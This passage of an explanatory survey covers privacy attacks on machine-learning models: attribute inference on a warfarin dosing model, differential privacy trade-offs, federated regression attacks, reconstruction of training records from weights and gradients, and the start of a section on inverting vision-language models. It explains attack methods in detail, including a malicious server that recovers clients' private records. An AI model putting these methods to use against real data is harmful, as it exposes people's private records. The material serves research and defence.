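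The researchers also compared patients in the model's training data with patients outside it. The attack was 3 points more accurate on the training patients for VKORC1 and 1.5 points more accurate for CYP2C9. The gap was small, but it persisted on average across 100 other splits of the data.

### Differential privacy and the simulated patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested whether differential privacy could prevent the attack. A training procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible models,

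Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 1, one patient's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.7. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, and at ε = 20 it is almost 500 million, so the guarantee is almost meaningless.

Two differentially private methods were tested at five values of ε from 0.25 to 100. One adds random noise to the coefficients of the regression's training loss before minimising it. The other releases a noisy synthetic version of the whole dataset, from which anyone can train a model.

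Noisy regression stopped most of the leakage when ε was 1 or less. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 percentage points better than the 36% baseline, and it worked no better on training patients than on others. From ε = 5, it again worked better on training patients, and by ε = 20 the results were close to those without privacy protection. The synthetic data leaked more at every setting, with attack accuracy of up to 63%.

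The researchers simulated a clinical trial to find out how the noise would affect patients. Each simulated patient received a starting dose from the standard fixed rule, the ordinary genetic model or a private version of it. A physiological model then predicted how the patient's blood would respond over 90 days, with the dose adjusted at simulated clinic visits. The researchers used the predicted clotting levels to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

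For ε up to 5, the private models generally did worse than giving everyone the same starting dose, which uses no genetic data. They raised the risk of a bad outcome by as much as 26%. The private models did better than the fixed dose only from ε = 20, where they no longer protected genotypes. No tested setting both prevented the attack and helped patients, but these outcomes were simulated with 2014 methods, and a better private method might do both.

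There is reason to expect the conflict to persist, though. At ε = 1 the attack became much less accurate even for the validation patients, who have no guarantee from differential privacy because their records were never in the training data. The noise protected them by blurring the relationship between genotype and dose, which the dosing model needs to be useful.

### Overfitting and influence

The 3-point gap between training patients and others is the part of the leakage that depends on having taken part in the study. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures attribute inference by this kind of gap. It defines the attacker's advantage as their success on people in the training data minus their success on people drawn from the general population, so the advantage is zero if the model captures only a general trend. Wu and colleagues had instead subtracted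 what an attacker could guess without the model.

One analysis of the warfarin attack covers a feature with two equally common values. Switching the feature from one value to the other changes the prediction by τ, called the feature's influence. In this analysis, the model's errors are Gaussian, with standard deviation σ_S on training records and σ_D on the population. If the model is overfitted, σ_D is larger than σ_S.

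The attacker picks the value with the smaller error. This goes wrong only when the true error is larger than τ/2 and in the direction of the other value's prediction. The probability of a correct guess is therefore Φ(τ/2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The advantage is the difference between the two groups:

advantage = Φ(τ/2σ_S) − Φ(τ/2σ_D)

Suppose σ_S is 1 and σ_D is 2:

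| Influence τ | Success on training records | Success on the population | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

For a fixed τ, more overfitting always increases the advantage. The effect of influence is less obvious. A feature with almost no influence is safe because changing it barely changes the prediction. A feature with a very large influence also has an advantage close to zero, but it is not safe, because the attacker infers it correctly for nearly everybody.

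On warfarin data from 4,819 patients, the measured advantage rose with overfitting, as the formula predicts. On Netflix film ratings, the attack could not infer whether a user had rated a particular film. The researchers could not vary overfitting and influence together on the Netflix data, so the prediction that advantage peaks at moderate influence has only theoretical support.

Another, indirect attack fills in each possible value of the hidden attribute, runs a membership inference test on each completed record, and picks the most common of the values that pass. On the warfarin data it beat the direct attack, which is surprising because both rely on the size of the model's error for each candidate value.

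Differential privacy can limit Yeom and colleagues' measure, the attribute advantage. An attacker who infers an attribute better for training members can also detect membership, by guessing the attribute of a fully known record and checking whether the guess is right. The advantage of this membership test equals the attribute advantage, and under ε-differential privacy no membership test can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.25, this limits the training-set gap to 28 percentage points. Above about ε = 0.69, the limit exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out. No value of ε restricts how well the attack works on members and non-members alike.

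### Gradient matching fails on regression

Overfitting matters more in federated learning, where an attacker may see models fitted to one organisation's data. In the usual form, several clients hold the same features for different people. A server sends them a shared model, each client trains it further on its own records, and the server averages the resulting models. The records stay with the clients, but the server, or an eavesdropper, can see how each client changed the model.

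Earlier attribute inference attacks on federated learning used the client's model updates. The attacker knows everything in the client's records except one sensitive feature, and searches for the values of that feature that would produce a gradient pointing in the same direction as the client's update. This is a limited form of gradient inversion, since the attacker has to recover only one feature of each record.

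Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025) found in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* that inferring a hidden attribute works much less well when the model predicts a number rather than a category. Four clients trained a small neural network on US census records, and the attacker tried to infer each person's gender. When the network predicted whether income was above the median of $39,000, the attack's accuracy was 71%. When it predicted the income itself, the attack's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, once a client held more than 256 records.

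An update combines the gradients of all the client's records, so each person's contribution gets harder to separate as the dataset grows. This is part of the problem, but it also affects classification, so it does not explain why the two tasks differ.

The alternative is to go back to the warfarin method and test each record separately against a model. For each person, the attacker picks the attribute value that gives the lowest loss:

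ŝ = argmin_s (y − f(x, s))²

Here x contains the known features and y is the person's actual income. This is the squared-error attack loss, with s as the only variable. Unlike Fredrikson and colleagues, Diana and colleagues do not weight the values of s by their frequency.

### A guaranteed accuracy

For linear models, Diana and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often this attack succeeds. If E is the model's mean squared error on the records under attack and θ is the coefficient of an attribute that is either 0 or 1, then

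accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E/θ²

The proof takes only a few lines. For person i, write the prediction as a_i + θs_i, where a_i is the contribution of the known features and s_i is the true value of the attribute. The model's error on the true record is e_i = y_i − a_i − θs_i. The attacker knows y_i, a_i and θ, and can solve for the attribute as if the model were exact:

s̃_i = (y_i − a_i)/θ = s_i + e_i/θ

The squared error for a candidate value s is θ²(s̃_i − s)², so the loss is lower for whichever of 0 and 1 is closer to s̃_i. The attacker can be wrong only if s̃_i is at least ½ from the true value, which requires |e_i/θ| ≥ ½, or e_i² ≥ θ²/4.

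If the attacker is wrong about m of the n people, those m people contribute at least mθ²/4 to the sum of squared errors, which equals nE. So mθ²/4 ≤ nE, and the share of wrong guesses, m/n, is at most 4E/θ².

With E = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the share of wrong guesses is at most 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, so the attacker is right about at least 84% of people. The typical error is 0.1, but the attacker guesses wrong only when the error is at least 0.25. With an average of E = 0.01, at most 16% of records can have errors that large.

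The bound holds for any distribution of errors, including the worst case, in which 16% of the errors are exactly 0.25 in the wrong direction and the rest are zero. With Gaussian errors of the same average size, Yeom and colleagues' formula gives a success rate of 99.4%.

The bound is zero when θ² = 4E, which means the coefficient is twice the root-mean-square error. With E = 0.01, this happens at θ = 0.2, and for smaller coefficients the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. If both attribute values are equally common, random guessing is right half the time, so the bound is useful only when it exceeds 50%, which requires θ to be above about 0.28. The attack can still succeed when the bound is not useful. For example, if the errors were Gaussian, it would succeed 84% of the time at θ = 0.2.

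### Attacking the client's own model

The bound improves as E falls, which suggests attacking the model that fits the client's records best rather than the shared one. This doesn't guarantee a better bound, because θ also differs between the two models. Diana and colleagues therefore first estimate the model the client would have obtained by training only on its own data, then pick the attribute value with the lowest loss under that model.

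For linear regression, an eavesdropper can work out the client's best model from its updates. If the client uses all its records in every training step, the change it makes is a fixed matrix times the difference between its best model and the model it received. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the client moves it from 0 to 1 in one round and from 2 to 2.5 in another. The change falls from 1 to 0.5 as the starting point rises by 2, so it would reach zero at 4, which must be the client's best value. With d parameters, d + 1 exchanges are enough for an exact answer. Training on random batches of records adds noise and makes the answer approximate.

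For neural networks, the eavesdropper takes the last model the client sent. A dishonest server can also return a version of the client's own model instead of the average, so that the client keeps training on its own data alone.

Diana and colleagues tested neural networks on three datasets. In two of them, the model predicted income and the attacker inferred gender. One of these had 10 clients holding records from Louisiana, and the other had 51 clients covering all US states and Puerto Rico. In the third dataset, two clients trained a model to predict medical charges, and the attacker inferred who smoked.

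| Attack | Gender, Louisiana | Gender, all regions | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, eavesdropper | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Two-step attack, eavesdropper | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Gradient matching, dishonest server | 60.2% | 53.4% | 87.3% |
| Two-step attack, dishonest server | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| Attacker given the client's best model | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

After 50 extra rounds, the dishonest server did about as well as an attacker who had the client's best model. An eavesdropper gained much less, and almost nothing on the data from all regions. Clients with fewer records were more vulnerable, as expected if overfitting is the cause.

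The extended version of *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) gives context for the 94.3% for Louisiana. The researchers divided the records so that clients would differ, giving half of them mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other half mostly low-earning men and high-earning women. At the setting in the table, about 90% of each client's records followed its pattern, so anyone who knew the pattern could have guessed gender from income with about 90% accuracy. When the researchers instead divided the Louisiana records at random and trained linear models, the two-step attack on one client reached only 59%. The smoking results also look less impressive given that most people don't smoke, so always guessing "non-smoker" would score well above 50%.

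In preliminary experiments on classification, the ranking reversed and gradient matching did better. Diana and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on linear classifiers. Suppose being a man raises the score for "high income". For anyone with a high-income label, a higher score always means a lower cross-entropy, so the attack always guesses "man", whatever the person's job, age or education. A numerical target avoids this because a prediction can overshoot. If a woman's other features already account for her income, setting the attribute to "man" makes the prediction too high and increases the loss.

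### The imputation objection

If smokers have higher medical bills, anyone who knows this can suspect from a large bill that a patient smokes, whether or not the patient's record was in the training data. Statisticians call this kind of guess imputation and routinely use it to fill gaps in surveys.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, raised this objection in a 2016 blog post responding to attacks such as the one on the warfarin model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, cite him for the view that learning about a population is "science" and not a privacy risk. On this view, a study harms its participants only by revealing things it would not have revealed if they hadn't taken part.

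The warfarin results largely support him. The attack beat the baseline by about 22 points on training patients and by about 19 on patients outside the training set, so a patient who refused to join the study would have been almost as exposed as one who agreed. The 19-point gain comes from the correlation between VKORC1 and the right dose, a medical fact that doctors want to use.

Jayaraman and Evans tested the objection directly, though on classifiers. They compared attacks on a trained model with imputation, in which the attacker has only a sample of similar records and uses it to train a predictor of the missing feature. On census and hospital data, two existing attacks and the researchers' own variant of one of them usually did worse than imputation, and often worse than always guessing the most common value. The best black-box attack, also their own, multiplied the model's confidence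 by the imputed probability, much as the warfarin attack multiplies fit by frequency. It scored between 64% and 83% on four attributes, but most of its success came from the prior, since imputation alone scored between 59% and 82%.

Zhao similarly reports in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that attackers gained a negligible advantage in inferring missing attributes from models that were vulnerable to membership inference.

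Jayaraman and Evans nonetheless reject the conclusion that such attacks are harmless, because the objection assumes that the attacker already knows the population. They varied how many records the attacker had and asked for the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. The figures are the shares of those 100 who were:

| Attacker's method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
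| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Best black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model's weights doubles the attacker's precision when the attacker has only 50 records, but the model adds almost nothing when the attacker has 5,000. In the white-box attack, the attacker looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the sensitive value, and so gets from the model the population statistics that a small set of records doesn't provide.

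The same reasoning applies to warfarin. The predictor that beat the attack by 5 points was trained on thousands of patient records, so anyone who already had those records would gain little from the dosing model. But the records in such studies are often private and the models public, so the published model may be the easiest way for most people to learn how dose relates to genotype. No comparable experiment has varied the attacker's knowledge for a regression model, so it is unknown how much that knowledge changes what an attacker gains from one.

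Jayaraman and Evans also endorse the computer scientist Graham Cormode's earlier argument that a more accurate inference about someone is a privacy risk whether or not that person's data was in the training set. McSherry's and Cormode's positions are factually compatible, but they differ over whether a model's publisher is responsible for what the model reveals about people in general. Yeom and colleagues' measure reflects McSherry's answer, and Wu and colleagues' reflects Cormode's.

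The choice affects which defences count as effective. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a model reveals, but it leaves strong population patterns intact unless the noise is large enough to destroy them. When Diana and colleagues trained the medical-charges model with ε = 1, their attack still identified smokers with 94% accuracy.

In federated learning, an attacker can learn a pattern in one client's data that is neither a population trend nor dependent on any one person's record. In the Louisiana experiment, the correlation between gender and income had opposite signs in the two halves of the clients, so the attacker could not have inferred it from the population. Differential privacy for individual records does not guarantee that such a pattern stays hidden.

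## Reconstructing training examples from a regression model's weights or gradients

A single prediction leaves an attacker uncertain about most of a person's features, but the model's weights contain far more numbers. One of the networks discussed below has about 4 million weights and was trained on 500 images of 3,072 pixel values each, or about 1.5 million numbers. An attacker who knows how the weights depend on the training data may have enough equations to solve for the data.

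These attacks aim to recover particular training examples, which is called record reconstruction. They need white-box access, and their loss compares weights, or changes in weights, instead of outputs. The attacker doesn't need to know anyone's target output.

### From trained weights to training images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, attacked classifiers with two classes. Such a classifier returns one number f(x), whose sign gives the class, and the labels y are 1 and −1. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the usual loss by making the weights larger, so the weights keep growing. Their direction settles down, however. Earlier theoretical work had shown that in many networks this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, meaning the smallest weights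 for which y·f(x) is at least 1 on every training example. Up to a scaling factor, the trained weights θ then satisfy

θ = Σ_i α_i y_i ∇_θ f(x_i), with every α_i ≥ 0

Here ∇_θ f(x_i) is the gradient of the output on example i with respect to the weights, whereas the earlier attacks used the gradient with respect to the input. The coefficient α_i is zero unless the example lies on the margin, meaning it is among those closest to the boundary between the classes.

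The attacker knows θ and can compute ∇_θ f for any image. The attack therefore starts from a set of random candidate images x̂_j, gives each one a coefficient, and adjusts both to minimise

attack loss = ‖θ − Σ_j α_j y_j ∇_θ f(x̂_j)‖² + a penalty on negative α_j + a prior term

The prior only keeps pixel values within their valid range. The attacker doesn't know the number of training examples, so the attack uses at least twice as many candidates as the attacker's upper estimate and labels half of them 1 and the other half −1. Surplus candidates can end up with zero coefficients or duplicate other candidates.

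Haim and colleagues trained one network to tell animals from vehicles and another to tell odd from even digits, each on 500 images. Their weight-matching attack recovered dozens of training images, somewhat noisy but clearly recognisable. Ordinary model inversion, which changes x to raise or lower f(x), gave only noisy or blurry class representatives on the same networks. In a toy problem with 20 training points in a plane, weight matching found all 20, while ordinary inversion found 7.

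### Weight decay takes the place of the margin

A regression model has no boundary between classes, so it has no margin either, and no comparable theorem exists for nonlinear networks trained with squared error. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, found another way to get the same kind of equation. They assume that the developer used weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

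training loss(θ) = Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

Here ℓ is any differentiable loss and γ is the strength of the weight decay. When training has converged, the gradient of this expression is zero. Writing ℓ′_i for the derivative of ℓ with respect to the prediction on example i gives

Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇_θ f(x_i) + γθ = 0

and therefore

θ = Σ_i α_i ∇_θ f(x_i), where α_i = −ℓ′_i / γ

The trained weights are a weighted sum of per-example gradients, whatever the training loss. The choice of training loss affects only the coefficients, which the attacker doesn't need to know because the search fits them. The attack loss is the squared distance between the trained weights and this weighted sum, plus the same limit on pixel values.

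For a squared-error loss of ½(f(x) − y)², the coefficient is (y_i − f(x_i))/γ, which is the model's remaining error on the example divided by γ. The coefficient is positive if the prediction is too low and negative if it is too high, so the attacker drops the penalty on negative coefficients and no longer has to assign labels to the candidates. An example that the model fits perfectly has a coefficient of zero and adds nothing to the sum.

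### One record can be read off, several blend together

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, is simple enough to solve by hand. The model is f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient with respect to w is x, and its gradient with respect to the intercept b is 1. If weight decay applies to the intercept too, the equation becomes

w = Σ_i α_i x_i and b = Σ_i α_i

Suppose the training data is a single record with features (3, 1) and target 6, and γ is 1. Training gives the weights (1.5, 0.5) and an intercept of 0.5. The attacker divides the weights by the intercept to get the features (3, 1) exactly. The attacker can also work out the target, because the model predicts 5.5 for this record and the coefficient α is 0.5, so the target is f(x) + γα = 5.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.

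Now suppose there were two records, (2, 0) with target 3.75 and (4, 2) with target 7.75. Training gives exactly the same model, so no attack on it can distinguish this dataset from the previous one without outside information. Dividing the weights by the intercept still gives (3, 1), which is now the average of two people's records and matches neither.

A large network differs from ridge regression because its neurons respond to different examples. A ReLU neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. In a network with one hidden layer, the weights of hidden neuron k are

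w_k = v_k Σ α_i x_i, summed over the examples that activate neuron k

where v_k is the neuron's output weight. Ridge regression gives the attacker one blend of the training records, but 1,000 neurons can give 1,000 different blends. If one record activates a neuron and another doesn't, their contributions differ, and the attacker may be able to pull them apart.

Records that activate exactly the same neurons remain a problem for reconstruction. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that, for two-class networks, an attacker can merge two such records with the same label into a point between them, or split one record into two, without changing the part of the attack loss that depends on the weights.

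They also prove that the false records can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training data doesn't fill the whole input space. 500 images with 3,072 pixel values each can never fill it, so some direction is perpendicular to every training image. Because the first-layer weights are sums of training images, moving an image in that direction changes no neuron's output. The attacker can add any amount of it to one copy of an image and subtract the same amount from another, and the sum stays the same. The argument also works for regression with weight decay, where the first-layer weights are sums of training inputs too.

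The attacker needs prior knowledge of the data to rule out false solutions, even when the network has more weights than the dataset has pixel values. Haim and colleagues had reasoned that reconstruction should be possible in this case because each weight gives an equation and each pixel value is an unknown, but many of the equations can repeat the same information. In Refael and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data and small photographs, the reconstructions ended up further from the training examples as the attacker's knowledge of the data's range became less accurate.

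The two groups also disagree about how training time affects the attack. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues conclude that more thoroughly trained networks are harder to attack. Both could be right, because Haim and colleagues' attacker knew the range of the pixel values, and Refael and colleagues' theoretical results apply to attackers without prior knowledge of the data.

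### Experiments with regression losses

Buzaglo and colleagues tested the weight-decay attack on regression networks trained with squared error, absolute error raised to the power of 2.5, and the Huber loss. The second penalises large errors more heavily than squared error does, while the Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The same attack formula recovered many recognisable training images with all three losses. Images on which the model had a larger remaining error were easier to recover, as expected from the coefficients.

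The researchers counted a reconstruction as good if it scored above 0.4 on structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. They chose this threshold by eye. Nearly all pairs above it looked alike to them, but so did some pairs below it.

The attack's success depends on the size of both the network and the training set. For networks trained with squared error on 10 images, the attack recovered all 10 once the hidden layers had more than about 50 neurons each. With 500 training images, it recovered at most 8%, or about 40 images, even when each hidden layer had 1,000 neurons. A classifier with 10,000 neurons per layer, trained on 5,000 images, yielded a few dozen good reconstructions.

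Weight decay made the attack easier in other ways. Haim and colleagues' attack had required unusually small initial weights in the first layer and had failed on convolutional networks, the standard type for images. With weight decay, the attack worked on networks with ordinary initial weights and on small convolutional networks. Without weight decay, the equation for θ holds only in the limit of endless training, but with it, the equation holds approximately once the training gradient is small. It is a little surprising that weight decay can expose individual training examples, since developers usually add it to reduce overfitting.

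The main caveat is that the "regression" models still sorted images into two groups, with targets of −1 and 1. Only the training loss came from regression. The derivation allows other targets, but the experiments don't show how well the attack would work on doses, prices or ages. The number of distinct labels might well matter. When classifiers were trained on 500 images, the attack produced 101 good reconstructions from one with ten classes and 40 from one with two.

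The networks also generalised poorly to new images. Their squared error on test images was between 0.69 and 0.88, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. Training ran for a million passes over a tiny dataset, which encourages memorisation.

A real attacker would also have trouble using the results. The researchers typically ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produces about 100,000 candidates for 500 training images. They found the good ones by comparing the candidates with the real training images, which an attacker doesn't have. *ImpMIA* (2025), a paper on membership inference, describes reconstruction from weights as still limited to simple models and a few thousand training examples.

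### A guarantee for squared-error training

In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the weights before and after training. This is plausible when a developer starts from a public model and trains it further on private data. The attack doesn't require weight decay.

Each step of gradient descent on squared error changes the weights by

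−η Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇_θ f(x_i)

where η is the step size. If the gradients ∇_θ f(x_i) stay the same throughout training, the steps add up to a weighted sum of them, and the total change in the weights has the form Σ_i α_i ∇_θ f(x_i). The attacker searches for inputs and coefficients that reproduce this change. For any given set of inputs, the best coefficients have an exact formula, so the search only has to adjust the inputs.

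The gradients do stay the same in a random-feature model. This is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so that training changes only the output layer. Tansley and colleagues prove that if the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability every training example has a reconstruction that is closer to it than the smallest distance between any two training examples. The proof makes several assumptions:

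- The attacker knows the random hidden layer and the number of training examples.
- All inputs are vectors of the same known length.
- Training has converged exactly, and no example has a coefficient close to zero.
- The neurons use a smooth, bounded function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which excludes ReLU.
- The attacker finds the true minimum of the attack loss.

The second assumption helps explain why this result doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, and a point between two different points on a sphere is inside it. An attacker who knows the length can therefore reject any merged record, and can't split a record into two without leaving the sphere. The last assumption is hard to meet in practice, because the attack loss can have many local minima and the proof doesn't show that a search will avoid them. The formula for the required width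 also contains an unspecified constant, so a developer can't use it to check whether a particular model is safe.

The experiments went beyond the theory by training every layer of ReLU networks. One set of tests used 10 or 100 small photographs with class labels. Another used 100 synthetic records with real-valued targets, each a linear function of the features plus random noise. That set is closer to ordinary regression than the tests by Buzaglo and colleagues. Training continued until the squared error was 0.0000001, so the networks had memorised the noise.

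The synthetic records had 60 features but varied in only 30 independent directions. Tansley and colleagues estimated these directions from the change in the first-layer weights, which is a combination of training inputs, and restricted the search to them. This worked as well as giving the attacker the true directions, and the network needed to be only about half as wide for good reconstructions as it did with the unrestricted search. The attack still worked reasonably well on five-layer networks trained on the photographs. But a wide network that has memorised 100 records is an unusually favourable case for an attacker, and the researchers advise against publishing wide models that fit their data by memorising it.

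An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a model's outputs, without access to its weights. In kernel regression, the prediction for an input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, so the outputs depend directly on the training data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reports reconstructing images from such models using only queries.

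### Gradients from a single training step

In federated learning, an attacker may be able to see a weight update from a single training step. With a batch of B records, the client's gradient is

g = (1/B) Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇_θ f(x_i)

This is again a weighted sum of per-example gradients, but the attacker no longer has to assume that training has converged. Gradient inversion starts with made-up inputs x̂ and targets ŷ, computes the gradient g(x̂, ŷ) they would produce, and adjusts them to minimise

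attack loss = D(g(x̂, ŷ), g) + a prior term

where D is some measure of distance. Most attacks of this type target image classifiers, for which the attacker can often work out the label before starting the search. With cross-entropy and a single image, the gradient for the output-layer biases is negative only for the correct class, so the sign reveals the label.

With squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output is 2(f(x) − y). Its sign shows only whether the prediction was too high or too low. The attacker knows neither f(x) nor y, so they have to recover the continuous target y along with the input x.

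If the last layer is fully connected and the batch has one record, the attacker can recover the record's hidden values and target exactly. Suppose the last layer computes 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 from two hidden values, and the client's record has hidden values (1, 3) and a target of 4. The prediction is 6, so the bias gradient is 4, twice the error, and the weight gradients are 4 and 12. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the hidden values (1, 3), just as dividing by the intercept recovered the record in ridge regression. The attacker can then compute the prediction, 6, and subtract half the bias gradient to get the target, 4. With several records in the batch, the division gives only a blend of their hidden values.

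*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this solution in an attack on forecasting models. In its main example, household smart meters jointly train a model to predict a day's electricity use from the previous day's. Both the input and the target are private, since either can show when someone is at home. The server follows the training procedure but tries to reconstruct the data from the gradients it receives.

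The researchers first tried existing attacks and found that the distance measure mattered a great deal. Many image attacks use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two gradients. For a model with one output and a batch of one, the squared-error gradient is 2(f(x) − y)∇_θ f(x), and changing the target alters only its length unless the error changes sign. Cosine distance therefore can't measure how far the target is from the prediction. A forecasting model has many outputs, and the gradient's direction depends on their errors relative to one another but not on the overall size of those errors.

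TS-Inverse instead uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients. This accounts for the gradients' lengths and limits the effect of extreme values. The table gives reconstruction errors for London smart-meter data with one record per batch, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2. The simpler forecasting model is a small convolutional network, and the harder one is a temporal convolutional network with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

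| Attack | Simple model, input | Simple model, target | Harder model, input | Harder model, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences (*Deep Leakage from Gradients*) | 0.993 | 0.006 | 1.136 | 1.079 |
| Cosine distance (*Inverting Gradients*) | 0.027 | 1.136 | 1.154 | 1.493 |
| TS-Inverse | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 0.194 | 0.106 |
| TS-Inverse with exact target | 0.024 | 0.000002 | 0.188 | 0.000002 |

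On the simple model, the attack using cosine distance recovers the input fairly well but not the target, as one would expect from the formula. On the harder model, neither of the older attacks recovers the input or the target.

The prior also had to change. Image attacks often penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but electricity use can jump from one reading to the next. In one test, this penalty raised the input error from 0.002 to 0.029. Meijer and colleagues replace it with three penalties suited to time series:

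- a periodicity penalty on differences between readings one cycle apart, such as the same time on two days
- a trend penalty on deviations from a straight line fitted to the series
- a penalty on readings outside a plausible range, which a separate network predicts from the client's gradient

The attacker trains the separate network on similar data they already have, using the pinball loss so that it predicts quantiles for each reading, such as 0.1 and 0.9. The penalty is zero when a reconstructed reading falls between the lower and upper quantiles, and grows as the reading moves outside them.

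These penalties help most when several records share a batch. With four records, the harder model and a different electricity dataset, the input error was 0.515 without any penalty. Quantile bounds reduced it to 0.144, periodicity to 0.163 and trend to 0.281, and the best combination reduced it to 0.124. But these results come from the best of several settings, which the researchers compared using the true data and only two runs per setting. On the London data, some strengths of the periodicity penalty increased the input error. An attacker without the true data would not know which setting to choose.

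The type of model also affects how much the attack can recover. GRUs, a type of recurrent network, process a series one reading at a time and discard some information at each step. When the forecasting model consisted entirely of GRUs, the attack recovered the general trend of a series but not its details. Meijer and colleagues attribute this to different input series producing the same internal state.

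### Certifying a recovered record

An attacker can judge a reconstructed face by looking at it, but a wrong row of census data may look as plausible as a correct one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an attack that includes a way to certify its results. The attack recovers whole records, including their targets, whereas the other work Diana led, on federated regression, infers hidden attributes.

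The attack requires a malicious server that chooses the weights it sends to the client. The client trusts these weights and returns the gradient for its entire dataset. The server can't change the model's architecture, and it knows only the possible range of each feature.

The server gives every first-layer neuron the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron responds to records beyond a different threshold along one direction. It also sets the later layers so that each of these neurons has a constant effect on the output, which the server can divide out. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the next neuron's leaves only the contributions of records between their two thresholds. If there is only one such record x, the difference in the weight gradients is βx and the difference in the bias gradients is β, where β is proportional to the derivative of the training loss for that record.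 Dividing the first difference by the second gives x.

The server still has to check that there was only one record. It does this by dividing the interval more finely in the next round and using new random weights in the output layer, which change the predictions and therefore the β of each record.

Suppose an interval contains the records (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β values of 2 and 1, so the server receives their weighted sum, (2, 1). In the next round, the β values are 1 and 3. If the new thresholds separate the records, the server receives (1, 0) and (0, 3), and some combination of these gives the old vector (2, 1). If the records are still together, the server receives only (1, 3), and no multiple of that is (2, 1), so the interval has to be divided further. Diana and colleagues prove that, if the records in the interval are linearly independent, this test gives the right answer with probability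 1.

The server finds the target by solving for the value of y that would produce the observed derivative. With squared error, the derivative 2(f(x) − y) falls steadily as y rises, so only one target fits. If the model predicts 4 and the derivative is −3, the target must be 5.5. The proof excludes losses such as absolute error, where the server could learn from the derivative only whether the target is above or below the prediction. The test for single records would also lose its guarantee with such a loss, because new weights might leave the derivatives unchanged.

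This attack is easier on regression models than on classifiers. A regression model with one output has one derivative per record, which all neurons share. In a classifier with several classes, each neuron receives a different mixture of the errors for all the classes, so subtracting neighbouring gradients doesn't cancel the other records. To attack a classifier, the server has to choose last-layer weights that make it behave like a regression model.

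Diana and colleagues tested the attack on a client with 2,048 California census records and a model that predicts income. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds, confirmed them all by round 12 and produced no false ones. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even with ideal information about how close together the records were. After 4 rounds, the earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, which the attacker couldn't tell apart. On house sales data, the new attack recovered every record within 11 rounds. When the attacker had to guess the spacing between these records, the earlier attack recovered at most 1,000 and produced about 420 false ones.

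These results assume that the client sends the gradient of a single step on all its data. Clients often take several steps on smaller batches before they reply, and the weights then drift from the values the server chose. Against such clients, the attack recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 census records in 30 rounds, depending on batch size and the number of passes over the data. The certificate also became unreliable, and in most settings up to a fifth of the records it accepted were false.

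## Reconstructing images from the text answers of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question about it, and answers in text. Suppose a company trains one on photographs of its customers, with their names as the answers. An attacker can choose a customer's name as the target output and search for an image that makes the model give that name. As in attacks on classifiers, the misfit term compares the model's output with the target, but it has to change because the output is now a sequence of words.

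Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) presented the first attack of this kind in *Model Inversion Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. It reuses the logit maximisation loss, introduced in a 2023 paper also led by Nguyen, and searches over the inputs of an image generator. The revised version, *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2026), changes the strongest form of the attack and tests one more model.

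### How the model produces an answer

Language models divide text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A typical vision-language model, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Hidden*, describe it, works in five steps:

1. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors.
2. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the vectors that represent words.
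3. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question.
4. It computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the first token of the answer.
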